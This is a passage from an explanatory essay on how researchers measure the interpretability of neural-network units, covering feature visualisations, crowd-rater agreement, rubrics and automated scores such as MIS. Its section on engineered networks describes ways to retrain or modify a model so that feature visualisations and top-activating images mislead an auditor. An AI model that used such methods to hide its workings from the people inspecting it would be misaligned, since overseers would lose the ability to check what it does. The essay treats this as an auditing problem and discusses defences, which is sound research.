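With the most extreme queries, both units are interpretable. At the 99th percentile only B is, and at the 95th neither is. A scores higher than B in the first row but lower in the other two. Real units can plausibly behave like this, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that almost all units scored lower as the queries became less extreme, but that a unit's score on the easy task poorly predicted how much its score would drop.

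The finding that all nine networks were about equally interpretable comes from the easiest level, and the researchers tested only two of them at the harder levels. Networks that score the same on extreme queries could still differ on ordinary ones, so the result about scale should also be reported with its difficulty level.

Psychologists who study perception often deal with this problem by choosing an accuracy and finding the difficulty at which people reach it. In a hearing test, for example, they can look for the quietest sound that a person detects 75% of the time. Researchers could similarly report the least extreme percentile at which people still predict a unit's responses with 75% accuracy. For unit A this would lie above the 99th percentile, and for unit B between the 95th and the 99th. This would show how far down a unit's range an explanation remains useful, but it would take many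 more than 30 answers per unit.

The score would still depend on the reference images, and someone would still have to decide how far below the strongest responses an explanation needs to work. Ruth, who cares most about the strongest responses, would be satisfied with a high score on extreme queries, but Karl would think it left most of the unit's behaviour untested.

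## 2021 to 2024: whether the images show what makes the neuron fire

The argument for synthetic images is that they show what makes a unit fire and leave out things that only appear alongside it in photographs. If an image shows something else, everyone who reads it correctly will give the unit the same wrong label, so agreement between people doesn't establish that the label is right.

### Covering part of a photograph

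In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues built an experiment on the idea that someone who knows what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how the response changes when part of an image is covered. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square over a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest, then asked people which copy activated the unit more. If the photograph showed a bird on a branch, one square might cover the bird and the other the branch. A person who mistook a bird detector for a branch detector would then choose the wrong copy.

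Five groups of 50 crowd workers each did 18 of these trials with different reference images. The "mixed" group saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and the "blurred" group saw photographs that were sharp only in the patch that most affected the unit's activation. Two of the researchers also did the task, as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68% | 69% |
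| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The 68% comes from the paper's abstract; the body gives 67%.) All four kinds of reference helped significantly, but the differences between them were well within the margins of error. Synthetic images raised the crowd workers' accuracy by about eight points, compared with about 32 points in the first experiment of 2020. Simple rules did nearly as well without any references. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky.

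These results don't support the belief that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do. They are weaker evidence that synthetic images contain little causal information, because the task was hard even for the people who designed it. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye, and if a unit responds to a texture that fills the photograph, covering any one part changes its activation little. The difference in activation between the two copies varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was large.

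Accuracy also varied between units. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they scored close to chance or just above it. On one unit they did clearly worse than chance, so whatever they were looking for led them to the wrong copy.

The synthetic images didn't produce much agreement either. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.33 between people who had seen photographs, 0.28 between people who had seen no reference images, and 0.14 between people who had seen nine synthetic images.

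### A feather detector with a picture of a doughnut

People in the occlusion experiment may have failed to use accurate feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, built networks whose visualisations are false, so that a unit can respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut.

A unit's feature visualisation can be manipulated with little effect on how the network handles photographs, because the search for the visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier to GoogLeNet that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier's output made a unit pass on a signal for feathers when the input was a photograph and a signal for doughnuts when it was synthetic. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer a misleading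 visualisation with this method, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

Their second method needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that output zero when activation is in the normal range and dominate when it is higher. This made the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

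An auditor could discover these additions by inspecting the network's design. Other researchers have changed the pictures without altering the design, by retraining the existing weights. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, used retraining to change which photographs activate a unit most, while its feature visualisation stayed the same. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) applies retraining to circuits, which are groups of connected channels. After retraining, the circuits consisted largely of different channels but looked as plausible to the researchers as the originals.

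Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrained networks to preserve the activations for photographs while making the search for a synthetic image end at a picture they chose. In a ResNet-50, the synthetic image for the wolf spider unit took on the eyes and spotted coat of a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%.

Bareeva and colleagues also propose a simple defence, looking at the photographs that most activate the unit. Because the retraining preserves the unit's response to photographs, these should still show what it detects. About 72 of the 100 photographs that most activated the wolf spider unit were the same before and after the manipulation, although the top photograph afterwards showed a Dalmatian. The defence works against their own method, but Nanfack and colleagues showed that an adversary could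 also manipulate the top photographs.

### Engineered networks and ordinary ones

Researchers who study their own networks can reply that nobody has tampered with them. Geirhos and colleagues largely accept this, and present their engineered networks as a proof of concept. An outside auditor can't rely on the same reply, because whoever trained the network may want to hide something. The engineered networks show that an image can misrepresent what makes a neuron fire even if the network is accurate and the optimisation worked as intended, but they don't show how often this happens after ordinary training.

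To look for the problem in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether synthetic images and photographs activate the same units on their way through GoogLeNet. They used units in the last layer, because each of these stands for a known class. They fed the visualisation of, say, the cat unit back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of cats. Their measure was a rank correlation, r, which is high if the activations that are large for one image are also large for the other. To put it on a useful scale, they also compared photographs with one another:

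s = (r_visualisation − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For the class "cat", a score of 1 means that the network processes the visualisation as much like a cat photograph as it does another cat photograph. A score of 0 means that the network processes the visualisation no more like a cat photograph than it does an aeroplane photograph.

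The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the early layers would be harmless if they only reflected different edges and colours, but the scores stayed low in layers where researchers have found detectors for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

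Synthetic images might score badly simply because they are unusual inputs. The researchers tested this with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled one another more than visualisations resembled photographs. Either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or synthetic images are far more unusual inputs than these photographs, which would give little reassurance about the visualisations.

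However, the check is stricter than it sounds. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so an eye in a different corner counts as a mismatch. Two photographs of cats may also share a sofa or a carpet, which a visualisation would leave out if it isolated the cause of the response. Both effects could lower a good visualisation's score, but they seem unlikely to lower it to that of an unrelated class.

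Whether a picture passes the check doesn't determine whether viewers will label the unit correctly. If the visualisation of the feather unit shows feathers, they will choose the right label even if the earlier layers process the picture very differently from a photograph, which means it fails the check. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, but viewers would probably call the unit a cow detector.

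The reply about tampering is therefore fair but incomplete, because ordinarily trained networks also process synthetic images and photographs very differently, and the manipulations exploit this difference. Some pictures are still a good guide to what makes a unit fire, as independent tests showed for the curve detectors in GoogLeNet, an ordinarily trained network, but most units have never had such tests. Geirhos and colleagues ran their check on the last layer of one network, so it provides little evidence about whether the pictures of units in other layers are right.

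### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better way of making the pictures could solve the problem. They treated a unit as a mathematical function f, which turns an image x into an activation between 0 and 1. They then assumed that the optimisation works perfectly and gives the viewer four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The viewer sees the images that activate the unit least and most, along with the two activations. The viewer may use any rule to predict the unit's activation f(x) for a new image x, but the rule has no other information about the unit.

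Suppose an image is a single pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1. Units A and B both have their lowest activation, 0, at brightness 0.2 and their highest, 1, at brightness 0.8. Unit A stays at 0 until brightness 0.5 and then rises steadily. Unit B starts to rise at 0.2, reaches 1 at brightness 0.5 and stays there. (The flat stretches create ties for the lowest and highest values, but a slight tilt would break them with little effect on the example.) A viewer who knows only these extremes must make the same prediction for both units at brightness 0.5, where A is at 0 and B is at 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 each time, and any other guess is further off for one of the two units.

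The general theorem says that for any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same pictures for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f′_max − f′_min) / 2

Pictures of a neuron's two extremes can't guarantee that a viewer will predict its activation better than someone who ignores them and always guesses halfway between the maximum and minimum. They can't even guarantee that the viewer will know whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

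The theorem holds for neural networks in general, for networks that fit their training data as well as possible, and for functions that only rise or only fall. The exceptions are very simple functions, namely constants and straight lines with a single input, which the viewer can recover exactly. Prediction also becomes easier if the viewer knows that the activation can change only slowly between similar images.

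This means there is no guarantee that people can predict a unit's responses from the images, but they may still manage it in practice. In 2020, people who had seen synthetic images predicted units' responses well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that people's way of reading the images may happen to suit the units in that experiment. People would then do badly on other possible units with the same images, and nobody knows in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. This matters less if ordinary training rarely produces the other kind. The researchers say they don't know how often it does, but they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

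They did find some evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction in its first steps. Units that turned less sharply tended to score higher in the forced-choice task, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turn size and score. But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had no relation to the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

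The theorem can be extended to top-activating photographs, since two units can share their top nine photographs and behave differently on everything else. It doesn't apply when someone also examines a unit's weights or its responses to weaker images, as Karl did when he scrolled down to the doormats. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisations to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them.

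### Pictures fitted to real activations

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues responded to such criticisms with a different method. They collect the parts of photographs that most excite a unit and record the activations these parts produce in a few earlier layers. They then search for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in each channel, instead of one that maximises the unit's activation.

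For example, suppose a channel has four positions, and an eye in a typical photograph gives activations of 8, 1, 0 and 0. A synthetic image covered in eyes might give 8, 8, 8 and 8. The method sorts both lists, compares them value by value, and changes the synthetic image to reduce the differences. This discourages the repeated patterns that make many visualisations hard to read. Because the lists are sorted, the eye can appear anywhere in the image.

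Matching photographs so closely could also reproduce irrelevant details, such as the grass behind a bird when the unit responds only to the beak. The researchers therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. They report, based partly on a user study, that the resulting pictures are easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

The pictures now depend on the choice of photographs and on the accuracy of the estimates. If the estimates fail to remove the branch behind a bird, the synthetic image may include the branch, and it will look more convincing than an older visualisation would. The method aims for typical activations instead of the strongest ones, so we can no longer argue, as Olah and colleagues did, that everything in an optimised picture is there because it made the unit fire more. A picture fitted to the activations of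 photographs should also do better on Geirhos and colleagues' check almost by construction, so a good score would be weaker evidence that it shows what makes the unit fire.

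## From 2022: raters, rubrics and how far they agree

Even if a unit's pictures are faithful, somebody has to decide whether they show a pattern and what to call it. To judge hundreds or thousands of units, researchers used raters, usually with written instructions and sometimes without telling them which network a unit came from. A rating is informative about the unit only if another rater would have given much the same one. Researchers can check this by having two people rate the same units, but simply counting how often they agree can be very misleading.

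### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Ruth and Karl look at the same 100 units and decide whether each one is interpretable.

| | Karl: yes | Karl: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: yes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Ruth: no | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 units, which sounds good. But each of them says yes 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they never looked at the pictures. If both handed out their verdicts at random in these proportions, they would both say yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the units and both say no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

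κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Ruth and Karl's agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. Their disagreement is easiest to see in the 30 units that at least one of them rejected, since both rejected only 10 of these.

If Karl called every unit interpretable, he would still agree with Ruth on 80 of the 100 units, but kappa would be 0. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If Ruth and Karl each said yes to half the units and again agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare if one set of units was mostly clear and the other was mixed.

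### Three descriptions for each unit

Kappa needs fixed categories such as yes and no, so it can't be applied directly when raters describe a unit in their own words. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected about 60,000 such descriptions by having three Mechanical Turk workers describe each of 20,000 units in seven vision networks. Workers saw the 15 photographs that most activated the unit, with the activating regions highlighted, and summarised the regions in one sentence. They were told that the regions might show several different things. They had up to an hour for each description but took about 30 seconds, and earned eight cents.

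For some units the three descriptions were nearly the same, as with "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another unit they were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be accurate, since snakes and poles are both long and thin, but they would lead to different predictions about a photograph of a garden hose or a fat brown toad.

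The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of one text with the most similar words of another, so that "dog" and "puppy" count as close. They also used the descriptions to train MILAN, a system that describes units automatically. One part of MILAN estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d for a set of highlighted regions E. Another part estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the same description for any unit at all. MILAN then picks the description with the highest value of

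log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that people seldom use. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 for units in general, while the corresponding probabilities for "legs of animals" are 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "legs of animals" scores −1.14, so MILAN chooses the more specific description even though people are slightly less likely to write it for these regions.

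For each network in the table below, the researchers trained MILAN on the other networks' units and compared its descriptions with the human ones. They also compared the labels from Network Dissection with the human descriptions.

| Network and training images | People with one another | Network Dissection with people | MILAN with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
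| AlexNet, Places | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

At face value, MILAN agrees with people better than people agree with one another, and so does Network Dissection, with its fixed list of labels, on the two ResNets. Hernandez and colleagues don't state whether they calculated the human figures the same way as the others, so the columns may not be strictly comparable. A system can also beat the human figure by giving typical answers, without understanding units better than people do. If three people guess a weight as 60, 70 and 80 kilograms, their guesses differ from one another by about 13 kilograms on average, while a guess of 70 differs from theirs by about 7 on average. MILAN's descriptions were plainer than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words instead of 4.5 and drawing on about 1,000 different words where people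 used 4,600.

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave every unit the same description, "depictions". This came closer to the human descriptions than any real method they tested, including MILAN. They concluded that the human descriptions are too noisy to serve as a standard. The result also shows why scores should be corrected for chance. Without a correction, a description that never varies can score well, just as a rater can by saying yes to everything. A fairer score would subtract the similarity between descriptions of different units, so that a phrase that fits every unit equally well would score zero.

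Without such a correction, small differences between systems' scores mean little. *DeViL* (2023) presents a newer describer trained on the same human data. Its average BERTScore is 0.382, compared with 0.381 for a general captioning system and 0.362 for MILAN. The three descriptions of a unit often differ by far more than these scores do.

The better evidence for MILAN comes from using its descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in the corner. They then tested it on photographs with random names, and the printed words often misled it. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than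 one point. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers didn't use the misleading photographs to decide how many units to delete. Three people might describe a text unit as "letters", "signs" and "words on a sign" and get a poor agreement score, but any of these descriptions could have helped to find the unit.

### Blinded ratings and a rubric

Neurons in a language model respond to text, so raters read passages instead of looking at pictures, but they make the same judgement. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested the softmax linear unit (SoLU), a new way of computing a layer's activations in which strong activations suppress weak ones. They hoped this would make each neuron respond to one thing. To find out, three of them took SoLU models and ordinary models of five sizes and rated 60 neurons from each model.

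For each neuron, a rater read about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the activating words highlighted, and had a minute or two to decide. The rater called the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. Raters were blinded to which model a neuron came from, so they couldn't favour their own invention.

In the four smaller sizes, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models. In the largest size, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggested that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes. If so, the rating depends partly on how much time the rater has.

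They published no kappa and didn't say whether the raters had judged the same neurons. One rater called about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two called about 40% interpretable. If the strict rater and a lenient one had judged the same neurons, they could have agreed on at most 80% of them, even if the lenient rater accepted every neuron the strict one did. Chance alone would have produced 56% agreement, so their kappa on those neurons could have been at most 0.55.

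All three raters accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, which was an improvement of 40 percentage points according to one rater and 20 according to the others. Blinding can't remove this difference, because raters can differ in strictness even when they don't know where a neuron comes from. The raters agreed that SoLU helped, but the size of the improvement depends on who did the rating. The researchers later lost confidence in the measure for another reason, which was that the passages came only from the top of each neuron's activation range. Further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one meaning there would have one meaning lower down.

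In 2023, the Anthropic group whose base64 direction had split into three used a more detailed procedure. A single blinded rater judged neurons and dictionary directions using examples from across their whole range of activation. The rater scored each one with a rubric, a scoring guide that divides a judgement into parts, rather than answering yes or no. The rubric allowed up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how consistently the activations fitted it, 3 for whether it also fitted the words made more likely to come next, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 out of 14 for directions and 0 for neurons.

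There was only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The 12-point gap is too large for ordinary strictness to explain, because a stricter rater would probably have marked down the directions too. Blinding may have been less effective than it sounds, though, because a rater who noticed that some items made sense and others didn't could soon guess which were the neurons. The rubric also awards points for confidence, which Colin and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to how far people's descriptions agree.

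A rubric is most useful when two people fill it in, because it can show where they differ. If Ruth gives a direction 12 points and Karl gives it 8, they may agree that the interpretation is specific but disagree about how well the activations fit it. They could then look at the same examples again and discuss only the fit.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used blinded raters in 2024, to compare two new designs of sparse autoencoder, Gated and JumpReLU, with existing designs, and concluded that the new ones were about as interpretable. Unreliable raters make such a conclusion more likely, because random errors shrink the measured difference between designs. If raters give the wrong verdict on 13% of items, whichever verdict is right, a true difference of ten percentage points will on average appear as only 7.4. Their conclusion is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how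 often the raters agree about the same direction.

### Twenty-five minutes for two directions

The raters at Anthropic were researchers with an interest in the task. Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people for an online survey and asked them about only two directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on photographs of birds. One direction responded to tree branches and the other to water.

For each direction, participants saw five strongly activating photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked as having low, medium or high activation. They described what the direction responded to, then predicted the level for every square in ten new photographs. The researchers had simplified the task by using three levels of activation instead of eleven, but it still took 25 minutes on average. At this rate, one person would need about 2,560 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to go through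 all 12,288 directions in the dictionary.

The researchers couldn't use the answers from five of the 21 participants, whose descriptions of both directions were missing or as vague as "I don't know" and "an object part". Dropping these answers was reasonable here, since most of the others recognised the branches and the water, but it is risky in general. If a direction has no clear theme, "I don't know" is the correct answer, and removing everyone who gives it will make the direction look clearer and increase agreement among the remaining raters.

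The 16 remaining participants mostly agreed on the names but not on the predictions. The average correlation between predicted and actual levels was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31. These standard deviations are the only published measure of disagreement, and they show how much participants' success varied, not how often they gave the same answer. One participant could tell low from medium activation for water, but not medium from high. Another noticed that stronger waves went with stronger activation.

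### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements are about how much of a pattern is enough. A rubric can remove many of these by setting a numerical threshold, such as the 80% in the SoLU rule. But a unit can still pass such a rule if its label is broad, as it could under the 75% cut-off that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014. The SoLU raters also applied the same written rule differently, because it didn't specify how much weak responses should count against a neuron. Practice on shared examples would probably have exposed this before the real ratings began. But raters can also learn to agree on a threshold that nobody has justified, and the share of interpretable units would then be repeatable but still arbitrary.

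People who see the same pattern can still disagree because they describe it in different words. For one unit, workers in the MILAN study wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three had probably noticed the same thin lines. Asking raters to name shapes before objects, or to use the narrowest phrase that covers every picture, should bring such descriptions closer together. A fixed list of labels would bring them closer still, but raters could not record a pattern missing from the list, a limitation that Network Dissection shares.

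Expertise matters most when raters have to name what they see. A unit that responds to terriers may look like a general dog unit to someone who doesn't know the breeds, and a neuron for base64 may seem to respond to gibberish. An hour of training on the task can't supply this kind of knowledge. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that crowd ratings may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require special knowledge, and they recommend using experts in such cases. Adding more lay raters would make the preference for simple descriptions look better established without correcting it.

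Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether photographs showed concepts as unambiguous as "lizard", and found that about 13% of the answers were wrong. This error rate is a serious problem when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard. A worker with this error rate will mark about 9 of them, but also about 129 photographs without a lizard, so most of the photographs marked "lizard" won't contain one. Two such workers, if their mistakes were independent, would agree on 77% of the photographs, but with a kappa of only 0.05. If half the photographs showed lizards, they would still agree on 77%, but kappa would be 0.55.

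Since these mistakes are largely random, collecting more ratings reduces their effect. If three workers err independently, the majority will be wrong less than 5% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues improved on simple voting by accounting for how rare the concept is. If one photograph in a hundred shows a lizard and a worker is wrong 13% of the time, a single yes means a 6% chance of a lizard. A second yes raises this to 31% and a third to 75%. Each rating cost them $0.004, so they could afford several for the photographs that matter. Test questions and better pay can also help, but they won't correct mistakes that all the workers make for the same reason.

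The remaining disagreement comes from the units. When Borowski and colleagues asked people how intuitive the synthetic images for three units were, individual ratings varied widely, perhaps partly because some images can be read in more than one way. If a unit responds strongly to dog faces and weakly to tweed jackets, two raters can have good reasons to judge it differently. A rubric can make them agree, for example by counting only the top half of the unit's activation range. This makes the ratings more reliable by changing the question, but the unit is still as ambiguous as before. It would be more informative to let raters record two patterns, or say which part of the range each label covers, and to report how their answers differed.

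Researchers can partly separate these causes by having several people rate the same units and asking some of them to rate the units again a month later. Raters who contradict their own earlier verdicts are probably being careless or guessing. If Ruth is consistent with herself but always accepts fewer units than Karl, they have different thresholds. If both are consistent and disagree only about certain units, they may know different things about what those units respond to, or the units may be ambiguous. An expert's rating of the same units could help distinguish these two explanations.

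## 2023 to 2026: image-similarity scores and model judges in place of people

From 2023, researchers used programs that compare images to score units without human raters. Such a program gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing per unit. Most of these methods treat a unit as more interpretable the more the images that excite it resemble one another. For the unit with seven dog faces and two rugs, a program can score the similarity of every pair of images and average the scores.

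The average depends on what counts as similar. Suppose two images score 1 if the dataset gives them the same label and 0 if it doesn't. The nine images, seven of dogs and two of rugs, form 36 pairs. The 21 pairs of dogs and the one pair of rugs score 1, and the 14 mixed pairs score 0, so the unit's average is 22/36, or 0.61. It would get the same score with two car bonnets in place of the rugs. If the dogs and rugs were all brown, a measure based on average colour might give the unit a score near 1. Ruth and Karl no longer have to argue about each unit, but someone has to choose the similarity measure, and that choice settles much of their disagreement.

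### The Interpretability Index

Klindt and colleagues made this average into a score called the Interpretability Index. For a unit or direction u, they took the M = 5 images that activate it most and computed

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

(Dividing by M instead of the number of pairs multiplies every sum by the same constant, so it doesn't affect comparisons.) They tried three measures of similarity: average colour, the dataset's labels, and LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS runs two images through a network such as AlexNet, measures how far apart their activations are in several layers, and adds up the distances using learned weights.

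To test whether LPIPS resembles human perception, the researchers had a program use it to take the forced-choice task. The program found the closest match to each query photograph among the nine strongly activating references, then chose the query with the closer match. The researchers compared these choices with those people had made for a ResNet-50 in 2023. They measured agreement by AUC, which shows how well a score separates two kinds of case and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in later ones.

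Klindt and colleagues call this a good first proxy for human perception, with room for improvement. However, the figure is for the simulated task, not the index. They preferred the index for their main analysis because the program's accuracy on the task was too often perfect to distinguish good directions from better ones. They also limited that analysis to one early layer, because LPIPS matched people best in early layers, and used a network trained on small photographs from ten classes.

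In that layer, they looked for directions that scored higher than single units. The best method was K-means, which sorts images into groups with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Its directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. This fits the hypothesis of superposition, but because K-means groups images by similar activations, a score for how alike the images are naturally favours it. Having people judge both kinds of direction would have been more convincing.

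### From similarity to a probability

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) tried to predict how often people would answer the forced-choice task correctly for a given unit. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) simulates that task with all eighteen reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly (E⁺) and nine that activate it least (E⁻).

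The researchers used DreamSim to measure the similarity between two images for the score. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes how DreamSim joins the outputs of three vision models to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers adjusted these models to fit people's judgements about synthetic images. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

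For a query image q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the nine images in a set E. The difference

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

is positive if the query looks more like the strongly activating references than like the others. The program does this for the stronger query, q⁺, and the weaker one, q⁻. It is right if Δ(q⁺) is larger than Δ(q⁻), and the gap between them shows how clear the choice is. Suppose the queries are a poodle and a bowl of soup:

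| Query | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle (stronger) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Soup (weaker) | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.12 |

The gap is 0.20 − (−0.12) = 0.32. To turn it into a probability, the researchers used the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0:

p = σ( (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / α )

With their value of α = 0.16, the poodle trial gives σ(0.32/0.16) = σ(2), or about 0.88. The MIS of a unit is the average of p over 20 such trials. (The paper prints α as a multiplier, but this must be a slip. Even the largest possible gap, 4, would then give only σ(0.64), or 0.65, whereas the paper reports averages of 0.99.)

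The 0.88 is an estimate of how often a person would choose the poodle, whereas the program itself would choose it every time. Halving α would raise the estimate to 0.98, and doubling α would lower it to 0.73. The researchers used 5% of the units that people had judged in 2023 to set α so that the scores covered about the same range as the human ones. Because α was the only number they fitted, they ran little risk of tailoring the score to those units.

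Recognising the weaker query helps, as it does in the human task. In the example, the soup's resemblance to the weak references accounts for 0.12 of the gap, which alone would give a probability of 0.68.

A high MIS also doesn't mean that a unit responds to one thing. Suppose photographs of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.6 and all others 0.1. If a unit's strong references are nine cats, a trial with another cat gives 0.96. If they are five cats and four cars, a cat gives 0.85 and a car 0.80, which would be fairly high scores for a unit as polysemantic as GoogLeNet's unit 55. The program in Klindt and colleagues' simulation would not have distinguished between the two units, because it used only the closest match, and a new cat photograph can match one of five cats as closely as one of nine.

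### How well the score predicts people

The researchers first compared the MIS with the human scores from 2023. Averaged over the units in each network, the two had a correlation of 0.98, but this figure is a poor test of the MIS. The comparison has 14 points for only nine networks, because two networks appear under several conditions. In the main experiment, people had scored about 80% on every network, so much of the spread among the 14 points probably comes from the trials with harder queries. A program can match that spread simply because less extreme photographs look less like the references. Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS also gave a correlation of 0.98, even though LPIPS was much worse at predicting single units.

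For single units, the correlation was 0.80 with DreamSim and about 0.5 with LPIPS. No measure could predict the human scores perfectly, because each score is based on only about 30 answers. The researchers simulated such answers and estimated that the best possible correlation was 0.82. DreamSim is so close to this limit that it would be hard to tell from the existing human data whether a new measure was better.

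They then tested the score on units that nobody had judged. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS, which averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 and 0.59. They had 236 crowd workers do the forced-choice task for these units. People did best on the units with the highest scores, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on the randomly chosen units from 2023. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values. The correlation for the new units was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation.

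This is the best evidence for the MIS, because the researchers made the predictions before they had the answers. It shows that the score can replace people in this task, although human judgments were still used to train DreamSim and set α. The program is trained to agree with human raters and uses the same eighteen pictures, so its correct answers, like theirs, can't show whether a unit responds to dog faces or fur.

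### Seventy million units

A program can score far more units than people can. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored over 70 million units in 835 vision models, using about 1,000 GPU hours. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost more than a billion dollars.

The average MIS of a model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet, which has a reputation for being interpretable, scoring highest. Models differed mainly in their worst units. The best units scored similarly in every model, but some models had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5. An average can hide this, since a model in which every unit scores 0.80 has the same average as one in which three quarters of the units score 0.90 and the rest score 0.50.

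Across the 835 models, MIS tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. The 2023 study had found no such relation for photographs, but it covered only nine networks. The same pattern appeared within a single network, a ResNet-50, which the researchers trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and scored after each one. Before training, its units already scored above chance, and their top images suggested that many depended on colour. The average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined while accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as the colour blue, which makes a fish more likely, and later replace them with complex features that are harder for people to understand.

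This may be right, but a complex feature could be easy to understand even if its top images look different from one another. A unit for musical instruments might respond to a violin, a drum kit and a church organ. A person would probably see what they have in common, but the unit might still get a low image-similarity score. The decline is certain only as a decline in how similar the images are to one another, as measured by DreamSim.

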